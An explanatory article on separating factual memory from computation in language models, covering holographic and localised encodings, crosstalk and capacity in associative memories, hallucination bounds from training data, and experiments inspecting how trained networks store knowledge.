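# Separate memory and localised encodings as ways to make language models more reliable

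## What it means to separate memory from computation

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the usual design, one very large set of numbers both stores the facts the model can state and determines how it turns a question into an answer. Separating memory from computation means giving these jobs to different parts, for instance by keeping facts in a table or database that a smaller network consults. One reason to do this is reliability, because when a great many facts share the same numbers, they may distort one another and cause small mistakes in otherwise good answers.

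### How an ordinary model recalls a fact

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from the vectors at earlier positions into the vector at a given position. The second, the feed-forward layer (or MLP), works on each position separately. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one matrix expands the vector into more dimensions, a nonlinear function filters the result, and a second matrix shrinks it back to its original size. The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible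 next token.

The weights start random. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous collection of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After billions of these shifts, the model can complete "Paris is the capital of", although nobody entered that fact by hand.

A database would look up a physicist's date of birth by finding the row for that person and reading off the date, but a language model has no such row. As the name passes through the model's lower layers, the feed-forward matrices respond to it by adding associated information to its vector, such as a profession, a country or a date. Attention then carries the relevant part to the place where the answer will appear. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a final attention layer that selects information according to the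 attribute requested. The role of each kind of layer varies between models. In those based on the Qwen family, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contributed more than feed-forward layers at the last token of the name. In either case, the model produces the date as the most probable continuation. If it learned little about the person in training, the same process still runs, and some date still gets the highest probability.

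Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, calls the knowledge in a model's weights "a hazy recollection" of the training text. In the 2025 interview where he used the phrase, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave rough figures comparing this knowledge with text in the prompt. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.07 bits of weights per training token. For each token in the prompt, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working state, about 35 million times as much. This is why a model answers questions about a book better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt.

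### Holographic and localised encoding

The distinction between local and distributed storage is older than language models. David Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, defined a local store as one in which each location helps to store only one message. In a distributed store, a location can help to store several. Ordinary computer memory is local. Willshaw was interested in distributed stores because they can survive damage to some locations and can work from a slightly wrong cue, as brains seem to. The drawback is that the record of one item may distort the record of another.

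The hologram was the model for such a store. To make one, a photographer splits a laser beam, bounces one half off an object and sends the other half, the reference beam, straight to a photographic plate. The plate records the interference pattern where the two meet. Every part of the scene affects every part of the plate, and one plate can hold several images if each has its own reference beam. Some researchers in the 1960s drew detailed parallels between holograms and the brain, but Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins argued in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969) that other devices could be better models of memory.

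*Holographic encoding* spreads each stored item over many weights and uses each weight to store many items. *Localised encoding* makes an item or operation depend on a small, identifiable set of weights or entries.

Tony Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, built a memory of the holographic kind on purpose. Each item is a vector of $n$ random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/n$. To tie a cue $c$ to an item $x$, Plate combines them by circular convolution into a trace $t$ that is no longer than either of them:

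$$t_j=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\,x_{j-k}, \qquad y_j=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\,t_{k+j}\approx x_j$$

with subscripts counted modulo $n$. The second formula runs the cue against the trace and gives back a noisy copy of $x$. Several pairs can share one trace by simple addition. In the example that *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) uses, the trace is red ⊗ cat + blue ⊗ dog, where ⊗ stands for the convolution. Decoding it with "red" yields something close to "cat", plus noise from the other pair. More pairs mean more noise. Plate reckons that 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items, well enough to recognise each item but too poorly to reconstruct it, so a separate memory of clean items has to find the nearest match.

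Plate's scheme has known cues, a known decoding rule and a clean-up step. The survey *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes such representations as specifically designed to be interpretable. Nobody designed the storage scheme in a language model's weights, and "holographic" describes it much more loosely. The forum post *Are (at least some) Large Language Models Holographic Memory Stores?* likens ChatGPT's weights to the holographic plate and the prompt to the reference beam, and offers the comparison as a metaphor for now.

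In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers, of 0.3 to 2.2 million parameters, to do three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 at once, and found that every major weight matrix contributed to all three. Reducing the learned change in each matrix to its 64 strongest components, at most half of the total, left accuracy between 3 and 87 per cent, depending on the model and training settings. But when Xu removed ten directions associated with addition, each a combination of many weights, accuracy on addition fell by 10 to 35 percentage points while the other tasks stayed within one per cent of their earlier accuracy. A learned procedure can therefore be spread across the weight matrices and still be separable in other coordinates. These results come from procedures learned by tiny models, and they don't show that a large model stores facts such as birthdays the same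 way.

### Diffuse errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A database with a wrong entry would have returned the same date each time, and someone could have corrected the entry, but DeepSeek-V3 has no such entry to correct.

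*Diffuse error* is a working label for a mistake like this one, a wrong detail that can appear in almost any answer and has no single identifiable source in the model. No benchmark measures it directly. Benchmarks count right and wrong answers or estimate factual precision, the share of a model's factual statements that are correct. A wrong birthday lowers the score equally whether it came from interference between stored items, sparse training text about the person, or a trained habit of guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to that habit, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

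Their account is also a serious rival to the storage explanation. It makes no assumption about transformers, and it extends to models that search for documents. If 20 per cent of birthdays occur exactly once in the training data, they expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong straight after training on that data, even if the data contain no mistakes. They allow that a particular architecture can add further errors. The theoretical case against shared storage concerns those added errors, and it rests on calculations of how interference grows as more items are stored. An outside store may have a further advantage, because it can keep a fact verbatim after a single appearance.

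### A scale of designs

Designs differ in how far they separate knowledge from the *backbone*, the part of a model that runs on every input. The table lists them in order, from no separation to the most.

| Design | Where facts sit | What removing one fact involves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | Throughout the backbone | Changing weights that also serve other facts |
| Sparse weights | In the backbone, with most connections forced to zero | Tracing the few connections involved, if they are few enough |
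| Lookup table | In a large array of trained vectors, of which the model reads a few rows per token | Finding the rows, which other facts may share |
| Memory module | In extra trained weights added to the backbone | Retraining or editing the module, or discarding it whole |
| Fact store | In a readable database outside the weights | Deleting an entry |

Lookup tables appeal to engineers because a table can grow with little extra computation per token. *Memory Layers for More-Factual Output* describes one such design from Meta, and Engram is a later one. Models such as Co-LMLM take the separation of memory from computation furthest, copying facts from a database as they write. Retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a document collection and puts what it finds into the prompt, also keeps text outside the weights, but it usually leaves the model's internal knowledge in place.

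A memory's place on this scale doesn't determine how localised its knowledge is. An engineer could unplug an entirely separate memory module, yet each fact inside it may still be spread over all of the module's weights. Conversely, an operation in a network with sparse weights may depend on a handful of traceable connections even though nothing sits outside the backbone. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, accordingly classes both learned modules and ordinary weights as *parametric memory*. It rates this class as harder to inspect and edit than outside stores, and weakest on auditing and deletion.

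Claims that a separate memory lets a model know more, makes its knowledge open to inspection or reduces its errors each need their own evidence. A module might let a model answer more questions without making any individual fact editable. Even when the facts in a database can be edited, the network that reads it might pick the wrong entry.

### Who argues for separation

In *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2024) argues that a language model is a statistical model of a knowledge base, but people want the knowledge base itself. In his example, a table lists the states where four business figures work, three in California and one in Oregon. Someone then asks about Karen Lynch, who works in Rhode Island and is not in the table. A database would return no record, while a statistical model of the table would give California, with 75 per cent probability.

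Dietterich proposes a modular system with separate components for language, factual knowledge, common sense, memory of past events, planning and reasoning. Facts would go into a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by named relations. For example, the relation "owner" could link a Las Vegas television station to its owner. A language model would query and update the graph, and the whole system would be trained together. The promised gains include "no hallucinations", easy updating and answers that people can trace to a source. Dietterich considers ordinary retrieval inadequate, partly because knowledge left in the model's weights can interfere with the retrieved documents. He also acknowledges gaps in the proposal. General rules and ongoing processes, such as a battery running down, are hard to represent as relations in a graph. Such a graph also requires a single coherent version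 of the truth, but people often disagree about what is true.

In *Large Knowledge Models* (updated July 2025), Eric Drexler proposes keeping memory separate from computation but not storing it in a human-readable format. Knowledge would instead be stored as vectors of the kind that transformers compute with internally. Drexler argues that these vectors can express more than text, and that models now have to reconstruct meaning from text every time they read it. Each item would be a distinct data object with its sources attached, so people could add, remove or update it without retraining the model or disturbing other items. The main claimed benefit is easier inspection and editing, with fewer errors only as a result of better sourcing. The proposal is a design direction, with no measurements to support it. A source label shows where a vector came from, but not whether the vector still represents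 what the source said.

Karpathy's argument is mainly about capability. Training on internet text gives a model both knowledge and general procedures for solving problems, which Karpathy regards as unrelated. The knowledge may hurt performance by encouraging the model to rely on what it has memorised when a task is unlike anything on the internet. Karpathy told Patel that researchers should look for ways to remove much of the memory and keep a "cognitive core", perhaps as small as a billion parameters, that would look facts up and recognise when it needed to. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes a June 2025 post describing a model that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". These claims are an informed forecast based on experience rather than experiments.

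*Digital Metabolism* (2026) also argues that memorising facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, wastes a model's capacity, because transformers have no built-in lookup operation and must imitate one through computation. *HRM-Text* (2026) offers some supporting evidence. It presents a compact model that did well on mathematics benchmarks after training on only 40 billion unique tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. This suggests that a model can learn mathematical skills without encyclopedic reading. It does not show that facts could be stored outside the model, because this model had no external memory and kept some general knowledge.

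### Whether knowledge and reasoning divide cleanly

The opposing view is that knowledge and reasoning support each other, so a model that lacks knowledge will reason less well. *SynthWorlds* (2025) tested this with pairs of document collections that had identical structure. One collection in each pair used real names, so memorised knowledge could help, and the other used invented names, so it could not. Models answered multi-step questions and navigated between pages, and these tasks were equally hard to reason through in both collections. The models did better with real names, and giving them retrieved documents narrowed the gap but did not close it. This is evidence that looked-up facts do not fully replace memorised ones. It is not decisive, because these models had learned their facts in their weights, and a model that had relied on an outside store from the start of training might use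 one better.

Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared answers from recall alone with answers after a reasoning stage, and located knowledge mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. Reasoning improved answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but sometimes made them worse in subjects that depend on knowledge. These results suggest that different layers handle knowledge and reasoning. However, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that recalling a single fact can involve layers that aren't adjacent, and that one layer can serve many facts. This finding doesn't support a clean division between lower and upper layers. In November 2026, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treated separating the two as an open research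 problem.

Karpathy accepts part of the objection. In a July 2024 comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy described demonstrations of thinking as "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He said models must therefore grow larger before they can shrink, because the larger models are needed to help rewrite that data. The cognitive core would also still keep a basic curriculum of facts, because a model that had to look everything up could not "think in your head", as Karpathy puts it. Nobody has yet worked out how much that curriculum should cover.

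## Why shared storage should cause scattered errors, in theory

The theoretical case against storing facts in shared weights starts with the linear associative memory, which is simple enough to analyse completely. It is a single matrix that stores pairs of vectors, each a key and a value. The key might stand for "Marie Curie, birthplace" and the value for "Warsaw". Multiplying the matrix by the key should return the value. All the pairs are stored in the same matrix entries, so the encoding is holographic.

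### Crosstalk in a single matrix

Suppose the memory holds $N$ pairs, and each key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers with length 1. To store a pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key. This gives a $d \times d$ grid called the outer product, $v_i k_i^{\top}$. The memory is the sum of these grids:

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

To look up item $j$, multiply $M$ by its key. Because $k_j$ has length 1, the result is

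$$M k_j = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j} (k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The first term is the right answer. The rest is crosstalk, a mixture of all the other stored values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with $k_j$. Perpendicular keys don't overlap, so they would produce no crosstalk, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors. A memory that holds more than $d$ pairs must have overlapping keys. Researchers call this superposition, and they call the unwanted effect of one item on another interference.

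If the vectors are random and $d = 1{,}000$, two keys typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. We can turn the noisy output into a definite answer by scoring each stored value by its dot product with the output and choosing the value with the highest score. The right value scores about 1. A wrong value's score is a sum of roughly $N$ terms, each the product of an overlap between keys and an overlap between values. Each term is about 0.001 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}/d$.

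With 10,000 pairs the standard deviation is about 0.1. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution usually lies a little under four standard deviations above the mean, so the best wrong answer scores about 0.4. The right answer scores 1, give or take 0.1, so the memory will almost certainly recall all 10,000 pairs. With 100,000 pairs the standard deviation is about 0.32 and the largest draw lies about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The best wrong answer then scores about 1.4, so most recalls fail.

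| Pairs stored | Standard deviation of crosstalk | Typical best wrong score | Recalls that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.4 | Almost none |
| 30,000 | 0.17 | 0.7 | About 7% |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 1.0 | About 45% |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.4 | About 90% |

Even at 10,000 pairs, interference affects every output. The crosstalk vector is about three times as long as the right answer, but it does no harm because it spreads over 1,000 dimensions and choosing the nearest stored value removes it. So the calculation implies that mistakes multiply quickly once the load nears a limit, not that shared storage always causes them.

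The mistakes look like diffuse errors. The memory returns a well-formed answer that belongs to another key, and no single pair causes the mistake. Deleting one of the other pairs typically shifts a score by about 0.001. Deleting the pair that the wrong value belongs to shifts it by about 0.03, still far too little to explain a score of 1.4.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved a general version of this result. With random vectors, perfect recall is possible as long as $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\log N$. The number of pairs can therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of entries in the matrix. Their proof requires each key to have a different value. If many keys share a value, as when thousands of people were born in the same city, the capacity of a linear memory can fall as low as $d$. They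 also analysed a two-layer network with the structure of a transformer's feed-forward layer, and found that its capacity is also nearly proportional to its number of parameters. Their construction in effect raises each overlap to a power. Squaring an overlap of 0.03 gives about 0.001, so unrelated keys interfere with one another much less.

### The same facts in a table

A table with 100,000 rows could hold the same value vectors, one per row. Reading row $j$ returns $v_j$ exactly, with no crosstalk. But the table needs 100 million numbers, 100 times as many as the matrix's 1 million. Even at 10,000 pairs, where the matrix makes practically no mistakes, the table needs ten times as many numbers as the matrix.

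This comparison can overstate how much storage a table needs, though. Scoring the matrix's output already requires a list of candidate values. If a table can use the same list, each row needs only a 17-bit pointer to the right value, so 100,000 rows take 1.7 million bits, well below the 16 million bits of the matrix with 16-bit numbers. This saving applies to a database that stores the word "Warsaw", but not to a lookup table of trained vectors. The table must also find the right row, and if several items share a row, as they do in Engram because of hashing, some interference returns.

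Damage affects the matrix and the table differently. Setting a random tenth of the matrix to zero lowers the correct answer's score to about 0.9 and the standard deviation of the crosstalk to about 0.095, so noise rises by about 5 per cent relative to the signal in every answer. With 10,000 pairs stored, this barely affects recall. With 50,000, the failure rate rises from about 45 per cent to just over 50 per cent, and the new failures could fall anywhere in the collection. Losing a tenth of the table's rows destroys a tenth of the answers and leaves the others intact, and anyone can list the missing ones.

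Shared storage, like separate storage, allows exact deletion. Anyone who has the key and value of a pair can subtract $v_i k_i^{\top}$ from $M$, which removes that pair and leaves the others unchanged. A trained network is hard to edit because nobody has a list of the keys and values it stored during training.

### Overwriting during training

Transformer weights resemble this matrix in one respect, because for each example gradient descent (the standard training method) changes a weight matrix by the outer product of the desired output correction and the input. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) used this fact to treat transformer weight matrices as associative memories, each a weighted sum of such products. Nichani and colleagues showed that a single gradient step on a simple loss produces $M$ itself. With longer training, the result differs from the plain sum because the size and direction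 of each correction depend on what the matrix already stores.

That dependence gives rise to errors in a memory that is nowhere near full. Suppose two people, A and B, have similar names, so that their keys overlap by 0.8. The matrix first learns A's birthplace, and then the training text turns to B. At this point the key for B returns $0.8\,v_A$, which is A's birthplace. Training corrects the mistake by adding $(v_B - 0.8\,v_A)\,k_B^{\top}$, after which B's answer is exactly right. But the key for A now gives

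$$M k_A = 0.36\,v_A + 0.8\,v_B$$

and the memory answers a question about A with B's birthplace. It holds two pairs, in a matrix with room for thousands. Going back and forth between A and B would eventually make both answers right, so the error comes from never returning to A.

On a larger scale, researchers call this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. In *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition*, Ororbia and Kelly (2021) describe how a network that learns a series of tasks forgets the earlier ones as it learns each new one. Developers of language models avoid the worst of this by shuffling the training text, so that common facts recur throughout training. A long-tail fact, one that rarely appears in the text, may occur only once. Every later document with an overlapping key then changes the weights that the fact depends on, and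 nothing restores them. Documents on unrelated subjects each overlap with it only slightly, but there are a great many of them, and their effects accumulate as crosstalk does.

The two mechanisms can also combine. According to *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, when a dataset exceeds a model's finite memory, the model fits new associations into space already in use, and associations at the same location interfere with each other.

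A half-trained model can produce similar errors for a different reason. Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer learning facts in which a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", determine an answer. They found a stage in training, which they call "hallucination", when the model's answer depends only on the relation, so it gives some capital city whatever the country. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) works out how long this stage lasts. When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often in training than each relation. Under ordinary gradient descent, subjects then take longer to learn than relations, by a factor that grows as the square root of the ratio of subjects to relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, they took about twice as long.

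The vectors for different words were exactly perpendicular in this analysis, so overlap between keys can't have caused the wrong capitals. Li and colleagues also found that an idealised form of Muon, a training method that evens out the size of updates in different directions, nearly closes the gap between subject and relation. Their model has a single simplified attention layer, and a large model may behave differently. Still, a wrong detail of the right type isn't necessarily caused by interference, and a better training method might remove some of these errors without any separate memory.

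### The case for distributed codes

Accepting crosstalk lets the matrix store more pairs. With $d = 1{,}000$, perpendicular keys allow 1,000 pairs, while random keys allow at least 10,000 with hardly any mistakes. It also helps the matrix generalise. If someone asks where Curie "came from" instead of where she was born, the new wording might produce a key that overlaps with the stored one by 0.8. The matrix then gives Warsaw a score of about 0.8, still double that of the best wrong answer when it holds 10,000 pairs. A table that needs an exact match would find nothing. But overlap between keys is also what let B's birthplace replace A's.

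Ororbia and Kelly make a stronger claim, that holographic memories like Plate's are "immune to the catastrophic interference" of ordinary networks. They give this as a reason to include such a memory in a planned cognitive architecture, but they did not test it there. The claim has some basis. In the example of the two similar names, if the memory simply added the two pairs together, the key for A would return $v_A + 0.8\,v_B$, which is still closest to A's own birthplace. A memory that only adds never subtracts what it stored earlier, but each addition creates more crosstalk, so it forgets gradually.

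Kumar (2026), in *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, tested a designed memory of this kind under heavy load, storing 272,115 facts from a standard benchmark in one vector of 1,024 numbers. Training adjusted the vectors for the entities and relations. The memory performed about as well as established methods on direct questions, but no better than chance on questions that required chaining two facts, even when the first step had found the right entity. When queried separately for the facts needed in the second step, the memory retrieved them only 0.26 to 0.48 times as accurately as the average fact.

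Kumar attributes this to interference in a crowded memory, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. When such a memory stores $K$ facts in $D$ numbers, the error grows as $\sqrt{K/D}$. With random vectors, the error here would be about 16 times the signal, and recall would be hopeless. The success on direct questions must therefore depend heavily on how training shaped the vectors for the 14,541 entities, and some facts may have been harder to learn.

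### How many facts the weights can hold

The matrix in the worked example also stores facts much less efficiently than trained language models do. With 10,000 pairs, each answer is one of 10,000 possibilities and so carries about 13 bits. Together the answers carry about 130,000 bits, or 0.13 bits for each of the matrix's million numbers.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how densely language models store facts. They generated biographies of invented people, choosing a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random for each. The choices are independent, so no pattern helps a model guess them, and the amount of information is known exactly. They trained transformers of many sizes from scratch on these texts and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits stored in its weights. When each fact appeared 1,000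 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. One person's five attributes contain about 47 bits, so they would take up about 23 parameters.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter held across several kinds of transformer, including some with no feed-forward layers. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce it, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. It also cites a projection that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

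Capacity is lower for rare facts, falling to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk text, so that only one training token in eight came from useful biographies. This cut capacity by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for those that appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, because the model learned to prioritise those passages.

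This result could arise because unlike documents overwrite one another's facts or because junk merely competes for space, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, how often a person appears in the training text matters at least as much as the model's storage capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store around 3 billion such biographies if it learned nothing else, but hardly anyone appears 1,000 times in its training text.

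### Escaping the limit by looking facts up

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that some limit of this kind is unavoidable for facts held in weights. The proof is a counting argument. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bP}$ different forms. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be a set of names, $\mathcal{A}$ a set of attributes, and $V_a$ the possible values of attribute $a$. If every combination of values is possible, each complete set of facts requires a different model, and there must be at least as many models as sets of facts. Taking logarithms gives

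$$P \;\ge\; \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\log_2 |V_a|$$

The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of names. Houliston and colleagues suggest setting $b$ to about 2, the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, instead of the number of bits used to store each weight.

They also proved that a transformer can avoid this growth by querying a database. They describe one with at most eight layers that reads the attribute from the question, writes the start of a query, copies the name into it, and copies the database's reply into the answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not the number of names or values, because it can use the same form of query for any name.

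The proof assumes that questions and queries follow fixed templates and that the database returns the right value for every query. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The facts still take up storage, but in a database whose size the theorem does not count. The lower limit applies to every fact stored in trained parameters, whether those are in the backbone or in a lookup table or memory module inside the model. Lookup tables and memory modules can still help by reducing the compute that extra parameters need or by keeping facts apart, but they have no special advantage under the theorem.

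Houliston and colleagues trained models of 2,000 to 600,000 parameters on invented biographies with four attributes. Models that had to memorise needed about 8 more parameters for each extra fact, or roughly 1 bit per parameter. Models with a database needed no additional parameters beyond around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, they memorised the answers even though they could look them up, and they failed when given a new database. With more facts, they learned to query. So access to an outside store does not by itself stop a model from memorising.

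They also found that memorisation took fewer parameters when the facts were correlated. Shared weights can exploit regularities between facts, while a list of separate entries has to contain each fact in full. Real facts have many such regularities, so the worst case in the theorem overstates how many parameters ordinary storage needs.

### Errors that start in the data

All of this explains errors by what happens to a fact after a model has seen it. Kalai and colleagues derive errors from the training data instead. Their bound uses the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, which is the share of training examples whose question occurs, with an answer, exactly once. For $N$ training examples, with probability at least 99 per cent, the error rate satisfies

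$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if they all ask for birthdays.

The bound applies to arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it. It assumes that the training examples contain no mistakes and that test questions follow the same distribution as training questions. The result also depends on calibration, which $\delta$ measures. $\delta$ is zero if the model and the training distribution assign the same total probability to the answers that the model gives more than a 1 in 364 chance. Ordinary pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, since otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

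With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 18 per cent minus $\delta$ for 100 million examples, and at least about 8 per cent minus $\delta$ for a million. The familiar rule that the error rate is at least the singleton rate is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

This result is mainly about facts the model never saw, rather than facts it saw once and forgot. The bound builds on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If many questions have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can come very close to the bound. Its error rate is what one would get by remembering every fact in the training data perfectly and guessing the rest at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of getting each date right. Perfect memory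 of the training text therefore would not bring the error rate below this level.

What counts as an error also depends on the framework. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the 2024 version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version separates valid answers from errors but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones.

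A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. After pretraining, developers could train language models to abstain too, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90 per cent sure.

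### Which errors a better memory could remove

Storage limits can also cause errors in this account. Kalai and colleagues list poor models as another source of error and prove a separate bound for them. If no setting of a model's weights can separate valid answers from invalid ones, the model must make mistakes however much data it is trained on. A network too small to store its facts is one example. Keeping facts in separate entries should remove errors from crosstalk, and storing them outside the weights should remove errors from overwriting. But adding parameters also reduces crosstalk, and repeating rare facts more often also protects them from overwriting.

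An outside store can supply facts absent from the training text if someone adds them. Otherwise, its main advantage for such facts is that a failed search is easy to detect. Unknown keys are also detectable in a lightly loaded matrix. With 10,000 pairs, a stored key gives a best score of about 1 and an unknown key about 0.4, so a threshold between them could trigger "I don't know". With 100,000 pairs, both kinds of key give a best score of about 1.4, so the overloaded matrix produces wrong answers and the score can no longer be used to detect them.

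How a model responds to a failed search depends on its training. In *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026), a language model queries a database as it writes. Its developers made a tenth of the lookups fail during training so that the model would learn to continue from its own weights when the database had no answer. The model can still guess in those cases, although a reader can tell which statements came from the database. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that a test that rewards guessing still does so when a search finds nothing.

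No improvement in storage would correct false statements that the memory has recorded accurately, or processing errors such as miscounting the letters in a word. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the prompt contained the word. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

The storage and data accounts make different predictions about the effect of model size. Two models of different sizes trained on the same text have the same singleton rate, and so the same bound on their errors for arbitrary facts, but the larger one should have less crosstalk. If errors on facts that both models saw many times fall as size increases, limited storage is a likely cause. If the errors are concentrated on facts that neither model saw, a larger or better-organised memory for the same text won't help.

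## What inspection of ordinary networks shows about storage and interference

Theory shows that shared storage can cause scattered errors once a memory becomes crowded, but not how crowded real networks are or whether crowding accounts for their mistakes. Researchers have tried to find out by inspecting networks not designed to keep facts separate.

### Arithmetic spread across every matrix

The clearest case of holographic encoding in a trained network still comes from Xu's study of arithmetic modulo 97. Xu trained networks on addition, multiplication and summing two squares, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and keeping the other half for testing. The study covered three model sizes and five strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. In all 15 conditions, the networks got about 98 per cent or more of the unseen pairs right.

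Training changes a network's weights, and Xu then tested how much of that change the network needs. Three methods each discard part of the change but keep the input vectors and output layers at their trained values.

Per-matrix truncation treats each weight matrix separately. It writes the change in the matrix as a sum of outer products, the kind of grid that stores one pair in a linear associative memory, and keeps only the largest. Joint truncation lays out all the matrices as rows of a single table and keeps the strongest patterns that they share. The path method uses the history of training instead. Xu saved the weights at many points, so that training traces a path through a space with one dimension per weight, and then found the directions in which the path extends furthest. If $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights and $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are the first $k$ of these directions, the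 rebuilt change is

$$\hat{\Delta}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\Delta\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

| Method | What Xu kept | Accuracy across the 15 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Per-matrix truncation | 64 components of each matrix | 3–87% |
| Joint truncation | Half of the shared patterns | 1–11% |
| Path method | 3 directions | 57–99% |
| Path method | 5 directions | 93–99% |

In Xu's experiments, accuracy after per-matrix truncation was 67 to 87 per cent at the lowest weight decay and 3 to 8 per cent at the highest, although Xu's summary describes it as chance-level, which would be about 1 per cent with 97 possible answers. The same architecture can therefore store the same arithmetic more or less diffusely depending on the weight decay. At the highest weight decay, the 64 components kept in the two smaller model sizes captured about 90 per cent of the change in each matrix, measured by squared size, but accuracy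 was only about 3 per cent without the smaller components.

The path method's success is less surprising than it looks, because the final weights are a point on the path. A single direction, the straight line from start to finish, would therefore rebuild the network perfectly. Each direction also contains a number for every weight, so five directions contain more numbers than the network. Even a random path can look simple. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long random walk through very many dimensions, the first direction accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation and the first two for about 80 per cent. In Xu's networks the first direction accounts for 90 to 97 per cent, but a steady drift from start to finish would also produce a similar figure.

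Xu could damage addition alone, and could also damage two tasks while sparing the third. Removing the weight directions to which addition and multiplication are most sensitive damaged both, but lowered performance on the sum of squares by less than one percentage point. Removing any one of the first three directions of the training path, by contrast, ruined all three tasks. Xu describes the tasks as separate in the network's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, but entangled in its weights. However, the removal test subtracts directions from the weights, so the tasks are separable there too.

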